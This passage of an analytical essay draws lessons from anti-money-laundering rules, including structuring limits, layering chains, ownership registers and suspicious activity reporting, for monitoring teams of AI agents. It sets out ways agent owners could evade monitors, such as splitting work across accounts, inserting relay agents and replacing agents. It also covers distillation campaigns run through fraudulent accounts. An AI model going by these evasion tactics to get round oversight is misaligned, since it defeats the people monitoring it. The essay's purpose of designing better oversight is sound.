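In March 2025 FinCEN ordered certain money services businesses along the US southwest border, such as money-transfer shops, to report cash transactions of $200 or more, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Joins the Government-Wide Pursuit of Cartels*. Six months later it raised the threshold to $1,000 to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses and extended the order from selected postcodes to whole counties, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. It expanded the area again in March 2026, according to Money Laundering Watch's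 *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026).

The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. It requires money services businesses in five Texas counties and three New Mexico counties to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 and to verify who is making them. Some Texas businesses are exempt for now because they won court injunctions. The order lists every postcode it covers and states that its terms are not confidential. It also encourages businesses to report customers who seem to be evading the $1,000 limit, since people can try to stay below the new published limit too.

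In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering another limit, so that banks would collect and pass on information about international transfers above $250 instead of $3,000. They withdrew the plan effective November 9, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Eyes Ban on Transactions with Shady Mexican Casinos*. The $10,000 limit may even rise, since lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director in July to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Lowering limits until splitting becomes impractical is therefore hard to sustain politically, because most people who cross a low limit have done nothing wrong.

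### Dividing work among agents

A provider or regulator might limit how much computing power a customer uses, how much an agent spends, how many agents form a group, or how many messages they exchange. The agents' owner could stay within any of these limits by splitting the activity.

| Limit | Divided activity | Total that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| computing power per customer | several accounts each use a share | computing used by all accounts with one owner |
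| spending per agent | several agents each pay a share | spending on one project |
| agents per group | several small groups pass results to one another | all agents linked directly or through others |
| messages per hour | the same messages take longer | messages over a month |

Tomašev and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. Their proposed market would have automatic circuit breakers that slow or pause trading when, for example, transactions between agents suddenly speed up. They expect advanced agents to slow down just enough to avoid triggering them. They also suggest quarantining agents that create new agents too quickly, but an owner could stay under that limit by having several agents each create a few.

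Agents can split their activity more easily than launderers can. Ten cash deposits take ten visits to a counter, while software can divide a job among ten accounts in seconds. But $10,000 is worth the same after ten deposits, whereas a job that depends on a long chain of steps may fail when several agents have to hand it over, as happened to the Minecraft teams that Kim and colleagues tested. A limit on group size therefore makes a dangerous group less dangerous, even if the group evades it, when the group has to split into pieces that work badly together. The pieces also have to exchange results, which leaves links that a monitor can find.

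### A campaign spread over thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes a real case of split activity. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic concluded that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these prompts and answers.

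A single prompt, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, could look harmless. The campaign became recognisable when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic traced the campaigns to the three companies using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

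This is good evidence that splitting can fail when one provider sees all the pieces. Because the accounts served one purpose, their requests had to be similar even when divided among them. Anthropic suggests that DeepSeek spread its traffic to get more answers, improve reliability and avoid detection, but does not report that each account stayed below a particular limit.

A dangerous team of agents might be much harder to find this way. Distillation requires an enormous number of answers, which leaves a lot of evidence, while seven agents preparing a break-in might send only a few thousand messages, each about a different part of the job. Anthropic's account also covers only the campaigns Anthropic found, so it gives no estimate of what share of all campaigns were detected.

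### Adding up the pieces

The most direct remedy is to apply the limit to the total. American banks already add up each customer's cash transactions within a day, which catches careless splitting. In 87 of the 235 case files TIGTA examined, the owner made several transactions on one day and the bank filed a report anyway, generally without the owner's knowledge.

Adding up deposits over a longer period would catch people who split them more carefully, but it would also flag more innocent customers. A shop that deposits $1,500 in cash every day never crosses the daily limit, but a weekly limit of $10,000 would flag it every week. Likewise, almost any busy team of agents will exceed a limit on messages if the monitor counts for long enough.

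For agents, the harder problem is knowing which activity to add together. Shared owners, payment methods and files can show that accounts belong together, but they can also mislead, because unrelated customers may reach a model through the same reseller. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so a total for the whole network would have included both. An owner who uses three providers would also have a separate threshold at each one unless the providers pooled their records.

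Congress also made the splitting itself a crime, and a provider could similarly forbid customers to divide their work to avoid limits. Such a rule would be hard to enforce fairly, because agent teams normally divide their work. A developer who starts ten workers to finish a job faster produces much the same record as one who starts ten to stay below a limit.

### Hidden limits and random checks

Tomašev and colleagues recommend criteria that change over time and are hidden from participants. Suppose a monitor allows each agent 100 messages an hour. An agent that knows this can send 99 without being flagged. If the monitor instead picks a new secret limit at random each day, between 50 and 100, an agent that sends 60 an hour has a 20% chance of exceeding it on a given day and an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten days. To be sure of staying within the limit, it would have to send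 no more than 50. But a harmless agent that sends 60 messages an hour would trigger just as many alerts, so this approach also produces false alarms.

Confidential limits can also leak. Jensen and colleagues mention several cases of bank employees who helped criminals, and warn that such limits may give a false sense of security. Agents might not need an insider to discover a limit if the monitor reacts visibly. A bank's alerts are hard to learn from because the customer isn't told about them, but a circuit breaker that pauses an agent at once reveals its approximate limit. Hidden criteria are therefore better for choosing cases to investigate quietly than for stopping agents automatically.

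Random checks avoid the problem because they do not depend on a threshold. If investigators examined 1% of groups each week, each group would have about a 41% chance of being checked within a year. Splitting into five would raise a dangerous group's chance of having at least one piece checked in a given week from 1% to almost 5%, and investigators could then follow the links from that piece to the others.

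The drawback of random checks is the amount of work. With a million clusters, checking 1% each week means 10,000 investigations, and if ten clusters were dangerous, investigators would reach one about every ten weeks. A smaller random sample could still deter owners who have a lot to lose from a single check, such as companies that need a licence, but it would do little to deter a criminal who can abandon the agents and start again.

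### Contesting a secret rule

The main objection to hidden criteria is that people cannot easily challenge a rule they are not allowed to read. If a monitor stops a hospital's scheduling agents and the hospital does not know what was measured, it cannot show that the stop was a mistake or adjust its agents to prevent another. Outsiders also have trouble judging whether the rule is fair. In the public version of TIGTA's review, rows of asterisks replace much of the passage on how investigators recognised structuring, because publishing it might help people get around the law. Courts did not test the criteria either. Only one of the 252 owners with legally earned money took the case as far as a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

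Defenders of secrecy can reply that criminal owners who knew a monitor's exact limits could keep their agents just below them, as people deposit $9,900 to avoid a report. A monitor could therefore keep the numbers secret but publish the kinds of behaviour it looks for. An independent inspector could read what was kept secret, as TIGTA did for the IRS, although TIGTA complained of long delays and of information that the IRS had improperly withheld. Crossing a secret limit would then only open an investigation, and any decision to keep agents stopped would have to rest on evidence that their owner could see and dispute.

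## Long chains and changing identities

Launderers can hide the size of a payment by splitting it, or hide where the money came from by layering, which means passing it through intermediaries. A dealer with $28,000 in cash could avoid a report by making three small deposits. He could also deposit the cash all at once as a restaurant's takings, then send it through five other people's accounts to a car seller. Adding up each customer's transactions would expose the splitting but not the layering, because every account in the chain has a different holder.

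The owner of a dangerous group of agents could do something similar. The seven-agent break-in team described earlier has nine of its 21 possible links, or 43%. Adding one relay agent to each link would give the graph 16 agents and 18 of 120 possible links, or 15%. The original seven would then deal with each other only through relays, so a program that looks for dense clusters would be less likely to find them. Premise 5 requires a monitor to recognise the group anyway.

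### From a state fund to a Beverly Hills hotel

A civil complaint that the US Department of Justice filed in July 2016 describes how money left 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. In September 2009 the fund agreed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with PetroSaudi, a private oil company. It sent $700 million of this to a Zurich account in the name of Good Star, a company registered in Seychelles. Officials at the fund told the sending bank that PetroSaudi owned Good Star, but according to the complaint the owner was Low Taek Jho, a Malaysian financier who held no formal position at the fund. Low denies wrongdoing and settled the government's claims in 2019 without admitting any.

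About $368 million then went from Good Star to an American law firm's client account, which pools many clients' money under the firm's name. Money from this account paid for a Beverly Hills hotel, a New York apartment and a private jet, among other things, and every step could be explained innocently.

| Payment | What it looked like |
|---|---|
| 1MDB to Good Star | a state fund paying its business partner |
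| Good Star to the law firm | a foreign company sending money to its lawyers |
| Law firm to the hotel's seller | lawyers completing a client's purchase |

The website Sarawak Report exposed the scheme in February 2015, more than five years after the first payment, using leaked company emails and files that Xavier Justo, a former PetroSaudi employee, had kept. The Zurich bank had Low on file as Good Star's owner all along, but the fund's officials had told the sending bank that PetroSaudi owned it. Comparing the two banks' records would have revealed the contradiction.

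Authorities can also act against an intermediary that serves several schemes. FinCEN found that the Swiss bank MBaer had helped launder money for Venezuelan corruption schemes and illicit Russian and Iranian activity, according to regalert.today, a site that republishes official notices. FinCEN proposed barring American financial institutions from holding accounts for the bank. Blocking a relay service that many suspicious agents use would similarly disrupt several chains at once, although a new relay is much easier to set up than a new bank.

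### How much of a chain a monitor can see

If a monitor sees each link with probability p, and the links are independent, its chance of seeing all k links in a chain is

P(whole chain visible) = pᵏ

With p = 0.8 and six links, this is 0.8⁶, or 26%. With ten links it is 11%.

Independence means that seeing one link makes seeing the next neither more nor less likely. In practice, whether a monitor can see a link often depends on the country or company involved. If 80% of chains run entirely through banks that share records and 20% entirely through banks that do not, a monitor sees 80% of chains in full, whatever their length. But a careful launderer routes every chain through one secretive country, so the monitor may see five out of six links in every chain and never see a complete one.

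Analysts therefore usually see only part of a chain. In the independent case, a monitor detects an average of 4.8 of the six links, and the chance that exactly one is missing is 39%. An analyst who could always infer a single missing link would reconstruct 66% of chains instead of 26%.

An analyst tries to fill a gap in a chain of payments by comparing amounts and times. Suppose $9.9 million enters a secretive bank on Monday and $9.8 million leaves it on Wednesday from another company's account. The two payments may belong to one chain, but if forty other payments of about that size left the bank that week, the match is little more than a guess. Launderers make matching harder by waiting, dividing the sum or mixing it with other money.

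Investigators can also start from a known end, such as the hotel, and work backwards. With the same figures, they would trace an average of about three links before reaching a gap (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁶ = 2.95). They can then ask a court or a foreign agency for the missing record, but this may take months. That delay is acceptable when investigating a past theft, but probably too long for a monitor trying to prevent an attack.

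Agents' messages can be easier to match than payments. If the same unusual file enters one relay and leaves another, it almost certainly passed between them. But an agent can reword or re-encrypt a message at every step, which leaves only timing and size to compare.

### The person behind the account

Even a complete chain may end at the wrong person. Some launderers recruit people to receive money in their own accounts and pass it on. If a criminal had recruited the student who collected £9,400 from fourteen strangers, her bank would have verified her identity correctly and still not known whose money it was. Launderers can also hide their ownership of a company by using a nominee, who appears as the owner on their behalf.

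FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) introduced a duty to identify and verify the beneficial owners of company customers, meaning the people who really own or control them. Banks had to comply by May 2018. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explains that a bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs it.

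Ownership shares multiply along each chain of companies, and the results add up across chains. A person who owns 60% of a company that owns half of the customer has an indirect share of 30%. In FinCEN's example, Betty owns 20% of the customer through one company and 16⅔% through another. Her total is 36⅔%, so she counts as a beneficial owner even though neither chain alone reaches the 25% threshold.

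Owners can again avoid a fixed threshold by staying below it. If five partners own 20% each, the bank has to identify only the person who runs the company. The check also depends heavily on the customer's honesty. FinCEN does not allow a company to name a nominee, but a false statement about ownership could still pass, because the bank may accept what the company's representative says unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the statement.

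### A register of owners, built and then emptied

A central register of company owners would let banks and police check a customer's answer against an independent record. In 2016 FinCEN's deputy director, Jamal El-Hindi, argued for one because criminals regularly used shell companies, which have little or no business of their own, to hide their identities, according to Banking Exchange's *Customer due diligence rule finalized*. Congress passed the necessary law in 2021. Reporting began in January 2024 and applied to tens of millions of companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

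The government then exempted American companies from reporting their owners, first through an interim rule in March 2025 and then permanently through a final rule in August 2026. FinCEN announced that it would also delete the information Americans had already reported. Some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change spared millions of law-abiding owners a burden without compromising national security, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026).

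The American register stopped covering domestic companies before it was clear how many launderers it would help catch. Britain opened a public register in 2016 but did not require owners to prove their identity until November 2025, so for most of that time a criminal could enter a false name. A register of agents would need identity checks and lasting political support.

On November 17, 2026, FinCEN also proposed reducing banks' own ownership checks (*Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Covered Financial Institutions*, linked in FDIC 2026). Under the 2016 rule, a bank had to identify a company's owners each time the company opened an account. The proposal would make permanent an exemption that FinCEN granted in February. A bank would check the owners when the company opened its first account, and again only if it learned facts that cast doubt on the earlier information or if its own risk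 procedures required it.

Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, reports that FinCEN estimated that companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year. FinCEN assumed that each of 14,554 institutions opens 1.5 such accounts every business day. The total includes first accounts, which would still require a check, so the number of checks saved would be smaller. FinCEN did not estimate the savings in dollars.

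WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes two other proposed changes. One would stop banks from accepting a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. The other would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status where other risk factors justify it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

WilmerHale, a law firm that advises banks, sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly, which is reasonable if a company's owners have not changed. But suppose a company opens an account in 2027, is sold in 2028 and opens a second account in 2029. The old rule would require the bank to ask about the owners again, while the proposed rule would require this only if the bank had noticed the sale or its own procedures called for a check. Information about agents would go out of date much faster, since an owner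 can replace an agent's model, instructions and tools in an afternoon.

### Agents that don't last

A bank account usually has one holder for years, while an agent may exist for only ten minutes. A coding agent starts several workers, collects their results and shuts them down, and an owner may restart an agent that has crashed or replace it with a better model. These changes can break a monitor's record of who did what, even when nobody is trying to hide.

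If an owner replaced 5% of agents every day, only 21% would last 30 days. After a week, a team of seven would have about five of its original members. The old and new teams would include nine different agents between them, with five in both, an overlap of 56%. The warning rule suggested earlier required an overlap above 70%, so it would miss this team even though it was still doing the same job.

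A monitor can partly solve this by tracking what outlasts the agents. A replacement often reads its predecessor's memory files, works in the same shared folder and charges its costs to the same account. The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem coordinated through a shared database, so a monitor could have followed that database even if every agent had been replaced halfway through. An owner who wanted to escape monitoring would have to change these too, and a team that loses its memory and files loses much of its progress.

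When an agent that holds the secret key proving its identity is copied, the copy holds the same key, so a log may record the two as one agent. A platform can prevent this by keeping the keys outside the agents and issuing a new key for every copy. The failures that Reid and colleagues examine include populations of replicating agents.

### Which agent created which

A platform that keeps a record of descent notes which agent created each new agent. If the Searcher starts a helper, the helper's entry names the Searcher, whose entry names the Planner. An investigator can follow the entries back to the person who started the Planner.

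This record is also a chain, so missing entries do the same damage as missing payments. If each entry has an 80% chance of surviving and six entries separate an agent from its owner, the investigator can trace the agent to its owner only 26% of the time. A better design puts the owner's identifier in every entry. The investigator then needs only the agent's own entry, so the chance is 80% however many generations there are.

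Banks already have a similar duty to pass on the sender's details with larger transfers. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN abandoned a plan to extend this duty to smaller transfers and cryptocurrency. But these details identify only the sender of the latest payment. When Good Star paid the law firm, they would have identified Good Star, not 1MDB. An agent's record should therefore keep the original owner's identifier through every handover, including those to agents that belong to someone else.

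The record also needs a rule for choosing the responsible person. Tomašev and colleagues mention the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many parties each contribute a little. The American rule for companies partly addresses this by requiring a bank to identify one person who runs the company, even if nobody owns 25%. A platform could likewise refuse to start an agent until one person accepts responsibility for it and all its descendants.

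Registration works only where someone can refuse service to the unregistered. Banks can turn away a customer who will not prove their identity, and life without a bank account is difficult. On the open internet, an agent without a credential can still read pages, send messages and pay in cryptocurrency, so its owner loses little by not registering. That is one reason no trusted issuer of credentials has appeared there. If large websites and payment firms began to reject unidentified agents, owners would have a reason to register, but criminals would also have a reason to pay other people to register agents for them. The monitor would then find a real person who might know almost nothing about the agents, as happens when banks question someone recruited to open an account.

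### What a long chain costs its builder

Each intermediary added to a money-laundering chain may want a fee and could talk to the police, whereas an owner of AI agents can add a relay agent for pennies. But each extra step also gives a monitor another place to notice suspicious activity, and gives the agents another chance to make a mistake in passing on the task.

The table assumes that a monitor sees each link 80% of the time and flags 2% of links as suspicious. It also assumes that each handover keeps the job intact 95% of the time, and that all these events are independent. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for criminal teams of agents.

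| Links | Monitor sees every link | Monitor flags at least one link | Job survives every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 6% | 86% |
| 6 | 26% | 11% | 74% |
| 10 | 11% | 18% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 33% | 36% |

Lengthening the chain from six links to twenty makes it almost impossible to see the whole chain, but it also triples the chance of a flag and makes the job fail nearly two times out of three. The owner could retry a failed job, but that would take more time and create more traffic. The delay alone could defeat the attack if it gives the target's defenders time to repair the flaw.

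The last column matters less when the relays only copy messages. A simple program can forward a file perfectly through twenty computers, so chains lose accuracy mainly where agents interpret a task or summarise it for the next agent. The loss also depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues observe that errors in software show up quickly, while early mistakes in long-term planning compound over the later steps. Errors in hacking also show up quickly, so a chain of hacking agents might lose less accuracy than a chain of planners.

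Not every step leaves a log that a monitor can read. A relay on a large provider's systems probably does, but a relay on the owner's private computer may not, and a careful owner would run the most revealing steps there. Long chains are therefore a much smaller problem for a company that runs all its own agents than for anyone trying to monitor the open internet.

An unusually long chain could also be a warning sign. An efficient team needs few intermediaries, since one coordinator can deal directly with every agent. A monitor could look for messages that several agents pass along without adding anything. Some of these chains would be innocent, such as when a customer reaches a model through two resellers, but the monitor could ask the resellers who the customer is.

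## What duties to monitor and report have achieved in banking

Resellers have to answer a monitor's questions only if someone has the authority to ask. Premise 6 is that someone has the duty to look for dangerous groups and the power to stop them in time. The banks' record shows what such a duty achieves and how it can go wrong.

### A public duty carried out by private companies

American law built up this duty in stages, starting with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-laundering programmes, and in 2001 it made the programmes compulsory. According to FinCEN (2026), a programme must include internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing.

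Authorities introduced the suspicious activity report in 1996 because launderers had learned to keep cash transactions below the fixed amount that triggers a cash report. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains that the authorities left "suspicious" vague on purpose. This gives launderers no simple rule to evade and means banks have to keep learning how laundering works. A bank generally has 30 days to file after it detects the suspicious facts, and the customer cannot sue it for filing.

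Banks pay for monitoring and reporting, but most of the benefit goes to the public. A bank that looks hard for launderers also loses their business. Governments therefore fine banks that fail to report. In August 2026, for example, FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services for wilful violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

Banks are not fined for reporting innocent customers. A specialist cited by Thomson Reuters observed that every institution punished over suspicious activity reports had failed to file them. A compliance officer who is unsure will usually file, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time but failing to file a required one can cost the bank millions.

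### The crying-wolf model

Takáts asked what happens to the value of reports as fines rise. His model follows a single transaction through five steps:

1. The transaction is either laundering or legitimate.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees a high or low warning signal, which is usually but not always right.
3. The bank decides whether to report. It can't convey how strong its suspicion is.
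4. The government sees whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering, a far higher share than in real banking, and that the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank sees a high signal for 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and for 90 of the 900 legitimate ones. A transaction with a high signal therefore has a 50% chance of being laundering, while one with a low signal has a 1.2% chance (10 in 820).

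If the bank reports only high signals, the government concentrates on the reported transactions. Suppose it finds out the truth about 82% of those and 2% of the rest. If each report costs the bank $100, the bank will also report a transaction with a low signal when

chance of laundering × chance that the government discovers it × fine > cost of a report

With these figures, 0.0122 × 0.02 × fine exceeds $100 once the fine is above about $410,000. The bank then reports all 1,000 transactions, so reports no longer give the government any information. The government has to spread its effort evenly and finds out the truth about 16.4% of transactions.

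| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Laundering cases proved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | does not monitor or report | 16 |
| $15,000 to $410,000 | reports the 180 high signals | 74 |
| above $410,000 | reports all 1,000 transactions | 16 |

The lower limit of $15,000 assumes that monitoring costs $9 per transaction. With a smaller fine, the bank would save money by not monitoring. Takáts calls the rise and fall in the last column the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates can reduce tax revenue.

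Takáts argues from the model that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government that worries more about laundering investigates unreported transactions more thoroughly, so failing to report is already riskier for the bank. If the government discovered the truth about 4% of unreported transactions instead of 2%, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $205,000.

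Low reporting costs also cause problems. If software cut the cost of a report to $1, a fine above $4,100 would lead the bank to report everything, but only a fine of at least $5,100 would make selective reporting better for the bank than not monitoring. No fine would then produce useful reports. Takáts suggests charging banks for each report and returning the money to the industry as a whole. He also suggests lower fines, and a period without fines for banks that report well. The problem is becoming more pressing, since Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in reports, many of little use.

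The model's weakest assumption is that a report contains only a yes or a no. Real reports include a written account of the grounds for suspicion, and investigators can search them by name, so a thousand weak reports hide a strong one less completely than in the model. The total loss of information in the last row of the table is implausible, though some loss is plausible.

### Do tougher penalties make reports worse?

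Takáts's own evidence comes from the United States. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The model predicts this pattern, but investigators' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 2001, and the figures include no comparison group.

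Banks describe the same behaviour. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of banks, writes that they have gradually lowered their threshold for filing reports. An American tax investigator quoted by Mondaq complains that "if everything is important, then nothing is important". Using Italian data, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) conclude that reporting sacrificed accuracy for deterrence and that bankers were likely to over-report.

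The best evidence against the model also comes from Italy. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks inspected by supervisors in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks that were not inspected. An inspection led banks to file about 18% more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit grades each report, and inspected banks filed about 1.7 more high-rated and 1.6 more low-rated reports each quarter. The share of high-rated reports did not change significantly. If the banks had been crying wolf, most of the increase would have been in low-rated reports.

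The increase came mainly from inspections that led to some action against the bank, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Gara and colleagues could not separate the effect of letters from that of fines. Their result shows that moderate pressure can produce more reports without lowering their quality, but it doesn't show what very large fines would do. Inspectors also did not choose banks at random, although the researchers tried to correct for this.

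By the banks' own grading, however, high-risk reports rose 17% after an inspection and low-risk reports only 7%. The banks may have looked harder for serious cases, or they may have wanted to appear to, and a regulator could not tell which from the banks' grades.

Gara and colleagues also summarise Unger and van Waarden's comparison of two countries that replaced fixed reporting rules with a judgement of risk. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks. In the United States, where supervisors relied more on harsh penalties, the number of reports rose but they did not become more informative. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that how supervisors enforce a duty matters as well as the size of the fines.

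A growing number of reports can also mean that a bank has more criminal customers. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) found that American banks under more pressure to make profits adopted laxer reporting policies, which attracted criminals and increased suspicious activity. Lower fines might reduce unnecessary reports from cautious banks, but they would also make it cheaper for banks under profit pressure to ignore money laundering.

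### Two banks that monitored on paper

The largest known failures involved banks that monitored too little, rather than the excessive reporting described by the crying-wolf model. Between 2007 and 2015, customers from outside Estonia, many of them Russian, moved about €200 billion through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. The law firm Bruun & Hjejle investigated for the bank and published its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian Branch* in 2018. The firm first examined about 6,200 customers with the most warning signs and considered most of them suspicious. It is unknown how much of the €200 billion was criminal.

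Danske's head office knew such customers were risky but long believed the branch's procedures controlled the risk. The branch had its own computer system, which the head office's monitoring did not cover, and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian. Howard Wilkinson, a manager at the branch, warned the head office in December 2013. Danske took until the end of 2015 to close the non-resident business. In 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

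The decisive warning in the case came from an employee, and monitoring software played little part in exposing it. In *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2021) assess the argument for paying people who give the authorities valuable information about such serious failures. They note that more than 180 countries formally comply with the global rules against laundering, but that experts increasingly doubt the results.

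From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. It deliberately excluded all domestic electronic transfers through the main clearing network and most cheques from its automated system, according to the Department of Justice. If laundered money had made up the same share of monitored and unmonitored volume, a system that detected half of it in the monitored transactions would have caught only 4% of the total.

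In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money, among other charges. IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) describes an anti-laundering programme that looked adequate on paper. But executives insisted that the bank's budget stay flat from year to year while its profits and risks grew, and the bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022. Regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly pointed out the problems.

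Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The largest brought cash to the counter, where employees could see it, and gave them gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing it. Five employees helped another network by issuing dozens of cash cards, which it used to withdraw money in Colombia. Better graph analysis would not have been enough, because some of the staff were working for the launderers.

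TD Bank agreed to pay about $1.8 billion and accept an independent monitor for three years. It also had to cap the assets of its US banks at $434 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). A cap on growth may deter a profitable bank more than a fine, but this one came a decade after the failures began. In Takáts's terms, TD behaved like a bank in the first row of the table, and it may have judged a penalty too unlikely or too distant to justify the cost of monitoring.

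For AI agents, this suggests that supervisors should first check how much of the network a provider monitors, because a provider could connect an excellent detector to only a tenth of its traffic and still produce a steady flow of reports.

### How much criminal money the authorities recover

The best-known measure of results comes from Europol, whose *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) covered the years 2010 to 2014. EU countries reported freezing or seizing about €2.4 billion a year and finally confiscating about €1.2 billion. Europol divided these sums by an estimate that illegal markets in the EU brought in about €110 billion a year:

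frozen or seized: 2.4 ÷ 110 = 2.2%

confiscated: 1.2 ÷ 110 = 1.1%

In *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023), Europol still put the share recovered below 2%.

Both figures are uncertain, because national records of confiscations are incomplete and nobody can observe the size of an illegal market directly. Criminals also spend much of the €110 billion in revenue on supplies, wages and living costs before any court could take it, so even perfect monitoring would leave the recovered share well below 100%. But if the true revenue were half the estimate, the authorities would still have confiscated only about 2% of it.

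In *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol compares the roughly $3 billion recovered worldwide each year with about $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, a recovery rate of 0.1%. He estimates that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the amount recovered. He argues that governments have mostly measured whether countries adopted the rules, when they should have measured whether the rules reduced crime. In a 2017 study that the National Law Review describes, 85% to 95% of the financial-crime managers polled disagreed that the reporting system was effective.

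Pol's comparison is a fair objection to justifying the system by the money it recovers. It is a weaker measure of the system's full effect, because confiscation is only one way to make crime less profitable. Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5% to 15% of the sum they launder. A gang that launders €100 million would then pay €5 million to €15 million in fees, compared with an expected loss to confiscation of about €1.1 million. Launderers can charge part of that fee because banks make laundering difficult. But the estimates are more than twenty years old, and many criminals launder their own money and pay no fee.

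Reports also help investigations that recover no money, such as those that lead to a drug dealer's arrest. Money Laundering News describes how investigators may review a hundred reports in a single case, some of which prove useful only after other evidence turns up. This makes it hard to say how many reports were useful. Aziani and Nazzari (2023) point out in *What Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture* that it remains unclear how far the reports identify laundering.

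There is some direct evidence that reporting helps. In *Organized crime, suspicious transaction reporting and anti-money laundering regulation*, Dalla Pellegrina, Masciandaro and Saraceno (2020) compared Italian provinces from 2009 to 2013 and took a favourable view of reporting's effect on a province's vulnerability to laundering. They also found that too many reports caused congestion.

The global benefit can be smaller than the local one, however, because launderers can move. Research co-written by the economist Alessandro Peri finds that rules against laundering in one part of the world can cause it to take hold elsewhere and in different forms, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). Requiring large AI providers to monitor and report could similarly push criminal owners of agents towards models they can run themselves.

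Nobody has shown that the benefits of monitoring match its costs, though the low recovery rate doesn't show that it is useless. Its defenders argue mostly that it deters crime and helps investigations, effects that governments have hardly measured. Anyone who introduces a similar duty for AI should decide in advance how to measure its results.

### Judging banks by effectiveness

On April 10, 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. It says a bank cannot, in practice, detect and report every illicit transaction, and that a programme can be effective without preventing every minor misuse. Banks would have to direct more resources to riskier customers than to safer ones. FinCEN (2026) presents this as a move away from "check-the-box" compliance.

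Under the proposal, regulators could still act freely against a bank that never set up a proper programme. If a bank had set one up, they could take major action over how it ran the programme only for significant or systemic failures. They would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before a major supervisory step and consider its advice.

This moves in the direction Takáts recommended, because a bank would have less to fear from an isolated missed case and so less reason to report weak suspicions. It would not excuse failures like TD Bank's, because FinCEN's examples of serious failures include a monitoring system that misses material volumes or types of transactions. FinCEN also warns banks against "paper programs" that meet the rule's wording without detecting crime.

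But under the proposal, a programme would count as effective if the bank had designed it reasonably and carried it out in all material respects, whether or not its reports had helped anyone. It is also unclear how examiners would recognise a programme that existed only on paper sooner than they did at TD, where they saw the problems for years. The higher bar for action could even lengthen the delay.

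The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The public comment period closed on June 9. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other bank regulators in April, issued its own version in July. Davis Polk's *Proposed AML/CFT program rules provide new framework for AML/CFT supervision and enforcement* (2026) notes that this version leaves out the duty to consult FinCEN.

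### Who hears about dangerous agents

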